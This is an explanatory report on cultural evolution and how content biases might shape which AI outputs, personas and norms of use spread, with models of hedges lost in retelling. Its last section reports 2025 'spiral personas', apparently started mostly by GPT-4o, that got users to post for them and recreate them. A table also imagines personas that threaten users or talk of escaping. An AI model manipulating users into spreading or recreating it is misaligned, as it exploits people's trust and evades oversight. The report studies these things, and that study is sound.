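# Content biases and the social spread of AI behaviour

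## How cultural evolution explains what spreads

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, texts, styles and habits become more or less common as people learn them from one another. Researchers in the field count the versions in circulation, ask which ones people pass on, and follow the counts over time, much as a biologist studies a population. They have applied this approach to fairy tales, baby names and prehistoric arrowheads. It applies just as well to the output of chatbots, which people screenshot, retell, paste into their own work and imitate in style. Most AI output goes no further than the person who asked for it. If the output that spreads differs systematically from the rest, the public picks up a skewed sample of what AI systems write. This report concerns one possible skew, that people are less likely to pass on AI content that is cautious or honest about how sure anyone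 can be.

### Genes, culture and biased copying

Most work in the field starts from dual-inheritance theory, the view that people inherit culture as well as genes and that each inheritance affects how the other evolves. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave the theory its standard form in 1985, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. The earliest mathematical models of cultural transmission date from 1973, according to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (2024), and drew on population genetics, the study of how gene frequencies change over generations. In an interview for *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* (2024), Richerson recalled that he and Boyd thought of culture and genes as "sort of co-equal evolutionary processes". At the time this put them at odds with the biologist E. O. Wilson, who in Richerson's view left no room for real cultural transmission.

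A cultural variant is one version of an idea, text, style or practice that people can copy and pass on instead of another. For example, "this drug may help some patients" and "this drug works" are variants of one claim. Cultural selection occurs when people pass on some variants more often than others, which changes the mix of variants in the population even if no individual changes their mind.

Variants also become more or less common by chance. Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants*, simulated small groups of agents who met in pairs and reused variants they had seen or produced before. Chance alone moves such a group towards a single variant, and a preference for better variants speeds this up. So if one style of AI answer dominates part of the internet, that alone isn't evidence that anyone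 preferred it.

Researchers sort the preferences into content biases and context biases. A content bias is a tendency to notice, remember or pass on a variant because of what it says. Copying a practice because it works well also counts. A context bias is a tendency to copy a variant because of who holds it, how well that person is doing or how common the variant is. Someone who reposts a chatbot's answer because it is alarming shows a content bias, while someone who reposts it because a famous programmer did, or because everybody else has, shows a context bias.

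It can be very hard to tell from a trait's spread whether people copy it for its own merits or because its owner is successful. In Alex Mesoudi's tutorial chapter *Model 4*, simulated agents copy whoever has the highest payoff, and the favoured trait spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Agents who judge the trait itself and ignore its owner produce almost the same curve. In a second simulation, each agent has two traits, one useful and one neutral. If the same agents tend to hold both at the start, the neutral trait spreads nearly as far as the useful one. Mesoudi gives the example of fans who copy a footballer's hairstyle along with everything else. A habit of hedging, or of flat assertion, could spread in the same way if it belongs to the AI product people find most useful.

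Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, doubts that the split between content and context is always the best way to describe how culture and cognition interact. AI output gives some support to this doubt, because a chatbot's confident tone is part of the content, but a reader may well take it as a sign of a competent source.

A content bias can affect what people pay attention to, what they remember and what they pass on. Eriksson and Coultas (2014) separated these stages in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, a study of urban legends, as choosing to receive a story, storing and retrieving it, and choosing to transmit it. Stubbersfield (2022) reviewed the evidence on each stage in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* and traced the scheme back to Allport and Postman's 1947 work on rumour.

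A feature that helps content at one stage may not help it at another. Stubbersfield points out that unpleasant things catch the eye quickly, but that the purpose of spotting them may be to avoid them, in which case attention would not lead to sharing. Similarly, people might scroll past a hedged answer because it is dull, yet a careful person deciding what to share might prefer to put their name to it. Online, the memory stage can be skipped, because someone who forwards a message doesn't have to recall it.

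### The transmission chain

The field's classic experiment, the transmission chain, mostly tests memory. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the method and published his results in 1932. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes how it works. The first person reads or hears some material and later writes down what they remember, the second person does the same with that version, and so on down the line, as in the telephone game. Researchers usually run several chains in parallel from the same original, because a change that appears in all of them is less likely to be an accident and probably reflects something the participants have in common.

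Bartlett used Native American folk tales, descriptions of sporting events and other texts. As people retold them, the texts became much shorter and lost most of their detail, leaving only the gist. They also moved closer to what his English participants already knew. Supernatural episodes that made no sense to the participants disappeared or turned into something more familiar. Bartlett concluded that remembering is mainly reconstruction and seldom exact copying.

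Later chain experiments have largely supported his conclusions. In one by Mesoudi and Whiten, participants heard about everyday events in small steps (a man opens a door, a man takes a seat at a table), and down the chain these merged into "he went to a restaurant", a phrase that did not appear in the original. Other researchers have used chains to look for biases towards gossip, threat or stereotype, and recently they have used language models as participants.

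Bartlett's result only suggests what might happen to hedges. A "perhaps" looks like the kind of detail that is lost when only the gist survives, but Bartlett used human-written stories and reports and didn't count qualifiers. Stubbersfield also stresses that participants in a recall chain choose neither what they receive nor what they transmit. A chain could therefore show that retelling strips out hedges, but not whether people would rather share a hedged claim or a confident one.

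### The arithmetic

A variant can lose a hedge as people retell it, which is transformation because the variant itself changes, or it can lose out to more popular variants, which is selection. Simple algebra shows how differently these two processes behave.

Take a claim that circulates in a hedged version and a confident version. Let p be the share of copies that are hedged, h the rate at which people copy the hedged version, and c the rate at which they copy the confident one. After one round of copying, the hedged share is

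p′ = ph / (ph + (1 − p)c)

The numerator is the number of new hedged copies and the denominator is the total number of new copies, so only the ratio h/c matters. Mesoudi's tutorial has the same formula, with copying rates of 1 + s and 1. If a fraction u of the hedged copies lose their hedge in the retelling, they become confident copies, and the hedged share is the result above multiplied by (1 − u).

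The numbers in the table are invented. They show how the formula behaves and are not estimates for AI content or for anything else.

| Rounds of copying | Selection only (h/c = 0.9, u = 0) | Loss of hedges only (h/c = 1, u = 0.2) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 40% | 38% |
| 5 | 37% | 16% | 11% |
| 10 | 26% | 5% | 2% |

With selection alone, each round multiplies the odds that a copy is hedged by 0.9, so the hedged share falls from half to about 26% after ten rounds. With loss alone, each round multiplies the share itself by 0.8, which leaves about 5%. Part of this difference arises because the loss rate, u, is 0.2 while the selection disadvantage is only 0.1, but even with u at 0.1, loss leaves only about 17%.

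Selection has an effect only when there are different variants to select between. If every copy in circulation is hedged, a preference for confident copies changes nothing. Loss of hedges would still have an effect, and at u = 0.2 it would reduce the hedged share from 100% to 80% in a single round. More generally, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) explain in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* that a content bias changes how frequent a variant is but not the variant itself, so its strength depends on how much variation there is. Boyd and Richerson's "guided variation", in which individuals modify what they have learned in some consistent direction and then pass it on, doesn't depend on existing variation.

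The formula also shows when hedged versions survive. While they are rare, each round multiplies their share by roughly (1 − u)h/c. With u at 0.2, hedged versions die out unless people copy them more than 1.25 times as often as confident ones. The formula leaves out people who add a hedge. If 5% of confident copies gained a hedge each round, 20% of hedged copies lost theirs, and people had no preference between the two, the hedged share would settle at 20%.

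How much of each process occurs depends on how people pass things on. Unless somebody crops out a caveat, a screenshot keeps every word, so u is close to zero and only selection remains. Telling a friend what the chatbot said is much more like one of Bartlett's chains.

### Attractors

Boyd, Richerson and their followers have focused mostly on selection, while the anthropologist Dan Sperber gives priority to transformation. On his account, called cultural attraction theory, people rarely copy an idea exactly. They rebuild it from what they took in, and traditions last because different people rebuild in the same direction. An attractor is a form towards which retellings drift from different starting points. Acerbi and Mesoudi illustrate this with Cinderella. No teller repeats the story word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep recurring.

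Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the everyday example of a student who copies a misspelt word from a lecturer's slide and corrects it without thinking. They also use made-up numbers to model how English speakers pronounce "data", a word borrowed from Latin. The two pronunciations, "dar-ta" and "day-ta", are equally good at producing more of themselves. But hearing "dar-ta" often leads people to say "day-ta", which fits the sounds of English better, while the reverse hardly ever happens. The model gives these two effects strengths of 4 and 0.1. "Day-ta" starts at one utterance in a thousand and reaches 86% after 40 steps.

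The mechanism would be the same if "day-ta" were a confident claim and "dar-ta" a hedged one. The confident version could become dominant even if nobody preferred it. Only experiments can show whether unhedged assertion is an attractor for AI answers.

The two schools have argued about which process determines the outcome when both are at work. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, answered Sperber with a model, which Acerbi and Mesoudi explain using beliefs about the moon. In the model, people's views lie between two coherent extremes, that the moon is a being with intentions and that it is a big rock. Imperfect learning pulls everyone towards the nearer extreme. If learners are even slightly more inclined to copy people near the "rock" end, the whole population ends up there, however strong the pull of the other extreme.

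Claidière and Sperber replied that this result assumes that selection favours a view which is itself an attractor, and that nobody near an attractor ever escapes it. Without these assumptions, the outcome depends on the strength of both selection and attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi find the reply more convincing, though they think only data can settle how much each force matters in a given case.

The first assumption looks doubtful for hedging. Suppose readers like "probably" best, but retellings drift towards a flat yes or a flat no. Selection then favours a form that retelling doesn't preserve, and the population settles on whichever extreme is closest to what readers prefer.

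Researchers use "attraction" in different senses. Claidière and colleagues count selection as a special case of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that attraction then covers all directional change, which dual-inheritance theory already covered. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found four different uses of the term. The narrow sense, transformation in a consistent direction, is the useful one for following what happens to a hedge. Few experiments measure selection and transformation side by side. Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of only one, Eriksson and Coultas's work on disgusting urban legends, in which both processes worked in the same direction and selection appeared to have the stronger effect.

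Whether a change is transformation or selection depends on the unit counted. Suppose a chatbot's answer consists of three claims and a caveat, and a user posts the claims without the caveat. The user has transformed the answer if the unit is the whole answer, but if the unit is the sentence, the user has copied three variants faithfully and left out a fourth, which is selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi see no single right choice of unit and recommend choosing one to suit the question at hand. Researchers who find that "hedges disappear" from AI answers therefore need to state what they counted.

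### Where AI systems come in

Dual-inheritance theory was developed to explain human culture. Richerson and Boyd, quoted in *Trust and Cooperation*, define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from other members of their species. Under a strict reading of this definition, something a user learned from a chatbot wouldn't count as culture until the user passed it on to another person. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) drop the mention of species and argue that machines now take part in every process an evolving culture needs, by generating variants, transmitting them and selecting among them.

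Their best example of generation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human player had a one in 10,000 chance of making. As measured by a stronger program, the quality of professional players' decisions had hardly improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after that match. Copying explains only part of the rise, as players also began to find moves that resembled neither AlphaGo's new moves nor earlier human play.

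Language models are the main example of transmission, since they pass on what is in their training text, including its biases. Recommender systems are an example of selection, since they determine which posts and people a user sees. Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2024), in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, simulated a population with an idealised recommender of this kind. The agents did better when they combined its suggestions with copying from their neighbours than when they relied on either alone.

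People also select among machines and their behaviours. Brinkmann and colleagues mention raters who pick the best of several answers during a model's training, customers who choose one product over another, and people who curate text for later models to learn from. They suspect that these choices reward machines for pleasing people. Their paper is a framework with examples, and they describe its table of likely effects as tentative conjectures.

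The question about caution concerns this last kind of selection, in which humans choose among AI variants. A language model can produce many versions of an answer, and people decide which to keep, share and imitate. Ranking algorithms matter because they limit what people can choose from, and training matters if people's choices influence later models.

People can copy outputs, personas or norms of use. An output, such as an answer, a turn of phrase or a picture, is the simplest, and copying it may take one click. A persona is a recognisable character that a language model presents across replies. It takes more work to copy, since another user has to get their own chatbot to present the same character, perhaps by pasting in the same instructions. A norm of use is a habit such as asking a chatbot before asking a doctor, or checking its answers before repeating them. These three need not spread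 together. For example, the cautious norm of checking answers might spread fastest after confident outputs turn out to be wrong.

### Four things that people call cautious

"Cautious" can mean at least four things when applied to AI output. Hedged language is wording that signals doubt, such as "may" or "the evidence is weak". Calibration means that a speaker's expressed confidence matches how often they are right. A warning is a statement that something is dangerous. It can be hedged ("this might interact with your tablets") or entirely confident ("never mix these two cleaners"). A refusal is a reply that the AI system will not or cannot answer.

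There is no reason to expect the four behaviours to spread equally well, so we can infer little about the other three from evidence about one. A confident warning is about danger, which people may be especially inclined to pass on. A refusal contains little to pass on except the fact that the system refused, though some users will find that funny or outrageous enough to screenshot.

Hedging and calibration are the easiest pair to confuse. If someone asks whether Paris is the capital of France, the calibrated answer is a plain yes. "Paris is generally believed to be the capital" is hedged and badly calibrated. A penalty on hedging therefore harms calibration only where the evidence is weak, and may even improve it where the evidence is strong by discouraging pointless qualifiers.

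When people don't share an answer with its hedge, the harm depends on what they share instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot answers 100 questions. It states 80 answers flatly and is right on 98% of those. It hedges the other 20 and is right on 60% of those. If people share only the flat answers, the public hears less about hard questions, but the flat statements it hears are still right 98% of the time. If people share all 100 and drop the hedges, flat statements are right only about 90% of the time, and their wording doesn't show which ones are weak. The same thing happens when people pass over a hedged answer and share a confident answer to the same hard question, from another system or a second try. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by counting how seldom people share hedged posts unless they also record what people shared instead.

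## The view that people's content biases favour emotional and threatening AI material

The first of the four views about what decides the spread of AI content is that the content itself matters most. People notice, remember and repeat material about danger, disgusting things and other people's behaviour, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A chatbot's claim that a common food additive causes cancer should therefore spread further than its measured paragraph on the limits of the evidence.

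The evidence for this view comes from experiments and field data on human-written material. None of the studies below tested how people pass on AI output, so applying their findings to chatbots is an inference. The inference is fairly natural, since people bring the same memory and fears to a chatbot screenshot as to a newspaper.

### Gossip and bad news

Some evolutionary theorists think that human intelligence evolved mainly to cope with complex social groups. If so, people should pass on social information better than other kinds. Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006) tested this with transmission chains in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), who reused the stories of several human experiments in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, report that the social material included a student's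 affair with a professor, while the non-social material included the weather and the student oversleeping and missing a lecture. Mesoudi and colleagues used all-male or all-female chains and scored retellings by counting how many of the original propositions (roughly, single statements) each person recalled.

Participants passed on gossip, defined as information about intense relationships between other people, in greater quantity and more accurately than facts about one person's behaviour or the physical surroundings. A second experiment gave the same result with equally coherent stories, so narrative coherence alone did not explain the advantage of gossip. In that experiment, participants passed on everyday social interactions as well as gossip, so social interaction was enough to produce the advantage, even without scandal.

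In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) passed a story about a girl flying to Australia down 92 chains of four people. Some events in the story were bad, such as sitting near a man "with a nasty cold", and some were good, such as getting a seat in business class. The bad events survived better than the good ones. Other events were ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. As the story moved down the chain, people increasingly retold these events as bad.

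Bebbington and colleagues expected anxious people to show a stronger bias, and they used videos to raise or lower participants' anxiety. Raising anxiety did not strengthen the bias, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on the public being frightened.

The ambiguous events are the most relevant to hedged AI answers. "This drug may affect the liver" leaves the outcome open, much as the event with the man and the bag does. If people treat the two alike, retelling will tend to drop the "may" and turn "affect" into "damage". But the experiment didn't include hedged sentences, and "may" explicitly signals doubt, which the event with the man and the bag doesn't.

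### Threats

Threats are only one kind of bad news. A running shoe that smells is unpleasant, for example, but one with a strap that sprains ankles is dangerous. *Origins of sinister rumors*, by Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer (online 2017, print 2018), compares these two kinds of drawback.

The American Council on Science and Health describes an experiment in which paid online participants read a short description of a product, such as running shoes or hair dye. Two of its eight sentences mentioned a danger, two mentioned some other drawback and four were neutral. Twenty-five people each chose seven sentences to pass on, the next 25 chose six from what they received, and so on for five rounds. If they had chosen at random, each sentence would have had a three-in-eight chance of surviving to the end. The sentences about dangers lasted longest, ahead of those about other drawbacks and well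 ahead of the neutral ones.

Blaine and Boyer then made the dangers explicitly unlikely, by calling them "rare" or putting the chance at 2%, but the dangers still came first. In a third version, the dangers competed with almost certain benefits (95%) and came first again, with the benefits a close second. Finally, the researchers asked people which statements they wanted to know more about. People chose the unlikely dangers 63% of the time, compared with 38% for the other drawbacks and 34% for the likely benefits. In the abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted, Blaine and Boyer conclude that a general taste for negative or emotional material can't explain the preference.

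Proponents of this view attribute the bias partly to "error management", the idea that minds evolved to favour the less harmful of two possible mistakes. Suppose taking a precaution means a loss of C, and the harm it prevents would mean a loss of L. The precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of harm is above C/L. If, for example, the losses are 1 and 200, the threshold is 0.5%, so a 2% danger is well worth mentioning to a friend. Each person who passes on such a warning may be behaving sensibly, but the public will still hear of 49 harmless cases for every harmful one.

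Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing calibrated content, because a careful chatbot would add qualifiers like "rare" and "2%" to a warning. It shows that a stated low probability doesn't stop people from choosing to pass on a warning. But participants could only pass on whole sentences, so the experiment can't show whether they would keep the probability when putting the warning in their own words.

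### Disgust

People have less obvious reasons to pass on something revolting, which is partly why Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, chose disgust for their three studies of urban legends. In the first, 63 Duke University students rated 112 legends on the emotions they aroused, their plausibility and how willing the students would be to pass them on. Students were more willing to pass on more disgusting legends, with a coefficient of 0.27 in the fullest statistical model, but interest (0.49) and plausibility (0.34) predicted willingness more strongly. Disgust had no clear effect until the researchers controlled for plausibility and similar factors.

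In a natural collection of legends, the disgusting ones might also be better in some other way, so for the second study the researchers wrote three versions of each of 12 legends. In one legend, a man finds a dead rat in his soda. In the mildest version he smells it and drinks nothing, in the middle version he drinks the liquid, and in the most disgusting version he swallows pieces of the rat. Forty-two students each read all 12 legends at one level of disgust. On a seven-point scale, willingness to pass a legend on was 0.71 points higher for the most disgusting versions than for the mildest, but only 0.07 points higher for the middle versions. The students preferred the most disgusting version to the mildest in 10 of the 12 legends, even though they found the most disgusting versions the least plausible.

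The third study examined legends that people had already passed on. Heath and colleagues coded 76 legends for seven disgusting motifs, such as contact with rats or eating something contaminated, and counted how many of ten urban-legend websites carried each legend. A legend's chance of appearing on a further site rose by about 20% with each additional motif.

Heath told Stanford Magazine that people select legends "not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons". That goes a little beyond the data, in which plausibility had a somewhat larger coefficient than disgust. People seem to prefer disgusting stories that they can believe. If the same holds for AI output, a chatbot's fluent, confident prose may help a disgusting claim spread by making it sound plausible.

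The preference for disgusting stories isn't universal either. Stubbersfield cites a later study by Eriksson, Coultas and de Barra in which Americans again preferred to share the more disgusting stories, but Indian participants preferred stories that made them happy or surprised.

### Stereotypes and impossible things

The evidence on stereotypes is more mixed. In one chain experiment by Yoshihisa Kashima, the story was about a wife who cooks for a dinner party where her husband hopes to win a promotion, but who goes out for drinks with friends beforehand. Early in the chains, people remembered the unexpected details better, perhaps because they stood out, but over whole chains the stereotypical details survived better. Lyons and Kashima later found that stereotypical details had an advantage only when participants believed they were telling the story to somebody. Storytellers who want to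 be understood rely on what their listeners already expect, and Stubbersfield concludes that the bias comes more from communication than from memory.

Counterintuitive ideas break a basic assumption about what kind of thing something is. A ghost, for example, is a person who can walk through walls. Ideas that are strange but possible, such as a very odd person, are called bizarre. Mesoudi and Whiten report that Barrett and Nyhof found counterintuitive items were passed along chains of people more faithfully than ordinary or bizarre ones. Tests of individual memory in France, Nepal and Gabon also showed an advantage for counterintuitive items. People recall lists best when these items are in the minority, and the Grimm tales that lasted tend to contain only two or three. Some researchers add that the impossible element has to help make the story coherent.

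A chatbot that says it loves the user, or resents being switched off, fits this pattern fairly well, because it is a manufactured object with a mind in an otherwise ordinary conversation. The effect may not fade as people get used to talking software. Stubbersfield points out that a concept can be counterintuitive without being surprising, and ghosts are still counterintuitive even though everyone is familiar with the idea.

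### Why arousal, negativity and social content differ

Arousal, negativity and social content are different properties that often occur separately, so "drama spreads" is too simple a summary. Arousal is how strongly something stirs people up, whether pleasantly or not. A chain letter from the late 1990s, which promised $1,000 from Bill Gates to everyone who forwarded it, was exciting but positive. A dull list of a product's faults is negative without being exciting, and a mild anecdote about two flatmates is social but may be neither negative nor exciting.

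Experiments also separate these biases. In *Chicken tumours and a fishy revenge*, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2017) passed urban legends along three-person chains with 120 participants. People recalled the strongly emotional legends more accurately, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. Bebbington's team found an advantage for negative events, but they compared good and bad events within a single story, where the two compete for space in memory. Mesoudi's team found that people passed on information about ordinary social interactions even when it wasn't dramatic.

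The three properties lead to different predictions about AI content. If arousal matters most, a joyful story about a chatbot that spotted a rare disease should spread as widely as a horror story, but if negativity matters most, the horror story should spread more widely.

A content bias needn't involve emotion. In *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection*, Fay, Tamariz and colleagues (2014) modelled a drawing game in which four groups of eight people developed signs for concepts such as "soap opera". They found significant evidence in 37% of the 64 histories of sign use that people adopted a sign for its own merits, and earlier work had linked the winning signs to ease of learning and use. People may similarly copy a plain AI answer because it is easy to learn and use.

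Content seems able to compete with the speaker's prestige. Berl and colleagues gave people invented creation myths told in high- or low-prestige accents. According to Stubbersfield, social, negative and biologically counterintuitive details influenced what people passed on more than the speaker's prestige did.

### Evidence from email, Twitter and headlines

The best-known evidence on arousal from outside the laboratory is *What makes online content viral?* (2012), in which Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman tracked nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles over three months to see which ones reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. An article one standard deviation angrier than average was 34% more likely to reach the list, and the equivalent figure for awe was 30%. Sadness, which is negative but tends to leave people inactive, made an article 16% less likely to reach it, and positive articles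 did slightly better than negative ones overall. Arousal, rather than negativity itself, predicted emailing. However, Stubbersfield cites a study in which people shared political news that evoked sadness more than news that evoked anger.

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), William Brady and colleagues studied words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate" and "shame". Across more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, each extra word of this kind went with about 20% more retweets. Negative language was retweeted more in tweets about climate change, and positive language was retweeted more in tweets about same-sex marriage.

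Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) tested the reliability of this result and found that counting moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than a deliberately absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z. They argued that almost anything can correlate with sharing in huge, noisy datasets. Brady and Jay Van Bavel later pooled the available studies and still found an average effect, though it was smaller than the original 20%. It seems likely that moral emotion helps a post spread somewhat, and that the benefit varies a good deal between topics and datasets.

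*Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), by Claire Robertson and colleagues, used data from randomised experiments, which better support a causal claim. The website Upworthy had randomly assigned visitors to see different headlines for the same story. Across about 105,000 versions and 5.7 million clicks, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. The 2.3% is relative, so a click rate of 1% would become 1.023%. That is a tiny effect for one headline, though it could add up for a publisher that tests thousands. The study also measured decisions to read a story, not whether readers would pass it on.

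Sharing on social media is less consistently negative. One analysis that Stubbersfield reviews found that negative tweets spread faster, but positive ones got more retweets overall and reached more people. On a French Facebook page known for health misinformation, people mostly socialised. Over half the posts had social content, and only 27.8% mentioned a threat.

### Retelling is different from sharing

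Most of the laboratory results come from experiments on recall, but people can forward a screenshot without having to recall what it says. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested whether this difference matters by using the same three stories in a recall task and a sharing task. Each story had an attractive and a neutral version, which differed in one detail. In the disgust story, about an outbreak in a hospital, the infection came either from faeces in the toilets or from people touching each other.

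In the first experiment, 1,080 people retold the stories in chains of three. In the second, 1,200 people said whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large network such as Reddit or with friends on their favourite platform.

| Detail added to the story | Retelling | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Survived better | Shared more (odds about 1.9 times as high) | Shared more (odds about 1.8 times as high) |
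| Threatening | Survived better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Disgusting | No clear difference | Shared less (odds about 0.7 times as high) | No clear difference |

These results weaken the view but don't refute it. Negativity helped in both tasks. Threat helped only in retelling, although both sharing estimates leaned towards the threatening version and were too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage. Any single result is limited evidence, because Acerbi used only one story for each bias, and the two versions of the negative story differed more strongly than the other pairs did. The retelling results also depended on the scoring method. The scores covered the whole story, but when Acerbi counted only the detail that differed between versions, disgust gained an advantage and threat lost its advantage.

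Participants were also reluctant to share anything. They said yes 27% of the time when anonymous and 18% of the time with friends.

Blaine and Boyer's participants chose threats without having to remember them, which seems to contradict Acerbi's result. The different tasks may explain this. Blaine and Boyer's participants had to pass on something to help a friend who was thinking of buying the product, so a danger was plainly relevant. Acerbi asked whether people would post a story that had nothing to do with them or their friends. The same person might warn a colleague about a chatbot's dangerous advice on a medicine and see no reason to post it online. A rival view goes further and holds that the sharer's aims and audience are the main cause of what gets shared.

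A single-file chain also gives each person only one source, and having several could help hedges survive. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes an experiment in which people learned better from two different demonstrators than from the same one twice. Online, people often see several versions of a claim, and one of them may still include the "perhaps".

The recall experiments are still a fair guide to what happens when people tell each other what a chatbot said. The sharing and field studies are a better guide to how screenshots spread. In those studies, high-arousal material tended to spread more, as did negative material, though less consistently.

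### What the view predicts for AI

The table applies each bias to the three things people can copy: outputs, personas and norms of use. Every prediction in it is an inference from the human evidence, and the examples are invented.

| Bias | AI outputs (inference) | Personas (inference) | Norms of use (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High arousal | Hilarious, infuriating or awe-inspiring replies outdo flat ones, good news included | Openly adoring or furious characters outdo neutral assistants | Rules attached to a triumph or a disaster outdo rules from a manual |
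| Negativity | Replies that predict failure outlast encouraging ones | People remember a spiteful character better than a kind one | "Never do this" outlasts "try this" |
| Threat | Alarming health or safety answers survive retelling, even when the danger is unlikely | Characters that threaten the user or talk of escaping | "Never give a chatbot your bank details", taught through a story about stolen savings |
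| Disgust | Recipes or remedies with a revolting ingredient, at least among Americans | Crude characters gain a little | "Check every recipe", taught through a stomach-turning meal |
| Social information | Verdicts on somebody's marriage or boss | Chatbots that appear to hold grudges, take sides or fall in love | Rules about treating people decently, such as writing your own condolence letters |
| Stereotype consistency | Replies that fit what the audience already believes about AI or about a social group | The cold, literal-minded machine | Rules that fit familiar ideas about users, such as "students only use it to cheat" |
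| Counterintuitive content | Replies in which software describes pain or a fear of death | An ordinary assistant with one impossible trait, such as feelings | "Say please, or it will remember" |

Some of these predictions conflict. The bias towards stereotype-consistent content favours depictions of AI as a cold machine, while the bias towards counterintuitive content favours depictions of a machine with feelings. With seven biases to choose from, almost any viral screenshot will fit at least one, so a collection of famous examples is weak evidence for the view. A proper test would compare a sample of AI output that people shared with a sample that they could have shared but didn't, to see whether alarming or social replies are more common in the first. It would also have to specify beforehand which bias should have the stronger effect when two conflict.

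### What follows for cautious content

None of the seven biases favours hedges. A sentence like "The evidence is mixed" involves no people, danger or emotion. Hedges are also easy to drop, because the surrounding text still makes sense without them. The view therefore predicts that people will tend to leave hedges out when they retell an answer and prefer answers without them when they choose between answers, though these experiments don't measure how large these effects are.

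Even when a chatbot gives both sides of a frightening subject, its answer may reinforce people's negative views. In a chain study by Jagiello and Hills on nuclear energy and food additives, people far down the chain received balanced information as well as the message from the person before them. According to Pacific Standard's *News on Scary Subjects Gets More Negative as It Spreads*, the researchers suggest that these people disregarded the positive side and took the rest as confirmation of the bad news they had just heard.

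Warnings should spread much better, at least when people are advising someone who faces the danger. Passing them on may even improve a person's reputation. In the five studies in *Threat-related information suggests competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015), participants compared two sources of information, only one of which mentioned a threat, and tended to judge the source that mentioned it more competent. A chatbot that gives warnings might also seem more competent. People's readiness to pass on warnings helps this kind of caution spread, but it may also distort the public's sense of risk. If people pass on a 2% danger about as readily as a near-certain benefit, what reaches the public will overstate danger even when every original answer was accurate.

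Horror stories can also teach cautious habits, whether or not the stories are true. Heath and colleagues recall the belief that strangers hand out booby-trapped sweets at Halloween. In a 1985 poll, 60% of parents worried about this, but the sociologist Joel Best checked every reported incident since 1958 and found a few minor cuts and many hoaxes. In another legend, gang members drove with their lights off and killed the first driver who flashed a warning at them. In many cities, this story weakened the habit of warning other drivers that their headlights were off. A frightening story about AI could likewise teach people to check a chatbot's answers, or discourage them from a use that was helping them.

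Refusals give people little to pass on, but a story about an AI primly refusing to help with something harmless can amuse or infuriate people, and both are high-arousal emotions. The refusals that spread would then be the silliest ones. People who saw only those would conclude that AI systems refuse far more often, and for worse reasons, than they do.

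## The view that some AI personas spread by getting users to copy them

On the content-bias view, people decide what to do with AI output. On the second view, some output encourages people to copy it, as the Bill Gates chain letter did. A chatbot is more adaptable than a letter because it can answer a user's doubts, draft a post and suggest where to put it. If only some personas lead users to recreate them elsewhere, those personas will become more common, even if nobody finds them especially accurate or interesting.

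Most of the evidence comes from one episode in 2025. Unlike the experiments on gossip and disgust, that episode involved AI output that people actually passed on. But nobody controlled who saw what, so the causes are much harder to establish.

### Spiral personas

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez (2025) investigated reports that chatbots were driving users into psychosis. She went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites by hand, in case an AI assistant distorted the results. She found some cases of psychosis, but far more often she found people who believed they had "awakened" a persona in their chatbot and who now posted on its behalf. The personas often wrote about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, so Lopez named them spiral personas.

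Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and only a few in the next few months, but the number jumped at the start of April. In her typical case, the user reports an awakening in April and introduces the persona on Reddit in May with a long manifesto that the AI wrote. By June the user and the AI have a project, such as a website or a campaign, and by July the AI writes nearly everything the account posts. Activity fell in August, and she thinks this was probably because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August. Lopez says that the timing varied a lot between cases and that she put the phases in this order partly to make a story.

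GPT-4o started the vast majority of Lopez's cases, though most large models could keep a persona going once a user brought it to them. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports that the organisation CivAI also found that GPT-4o seemed to have started most of the cases it examined. But OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost a year before the jump in cases, so something else must have changed. Lopez mainly suspects an update of 27 March 2025. The 10 April update that let ChatGPT remember past chats and the late-April update that users criticised as too flattering both came after the jump.

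The link to GPT-4o also needs a baseline. In a separate calculation, Lopez assumes that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT queries. At that rate, about 65% of ChatGPT cases would have started with GPT-4o even if it were no more prone to them than other models. Only a share above 65% would be evidence of a link to GPT-4o in particular, and Lopez doesn't give an exact figure for her cases.

### Routes of spread

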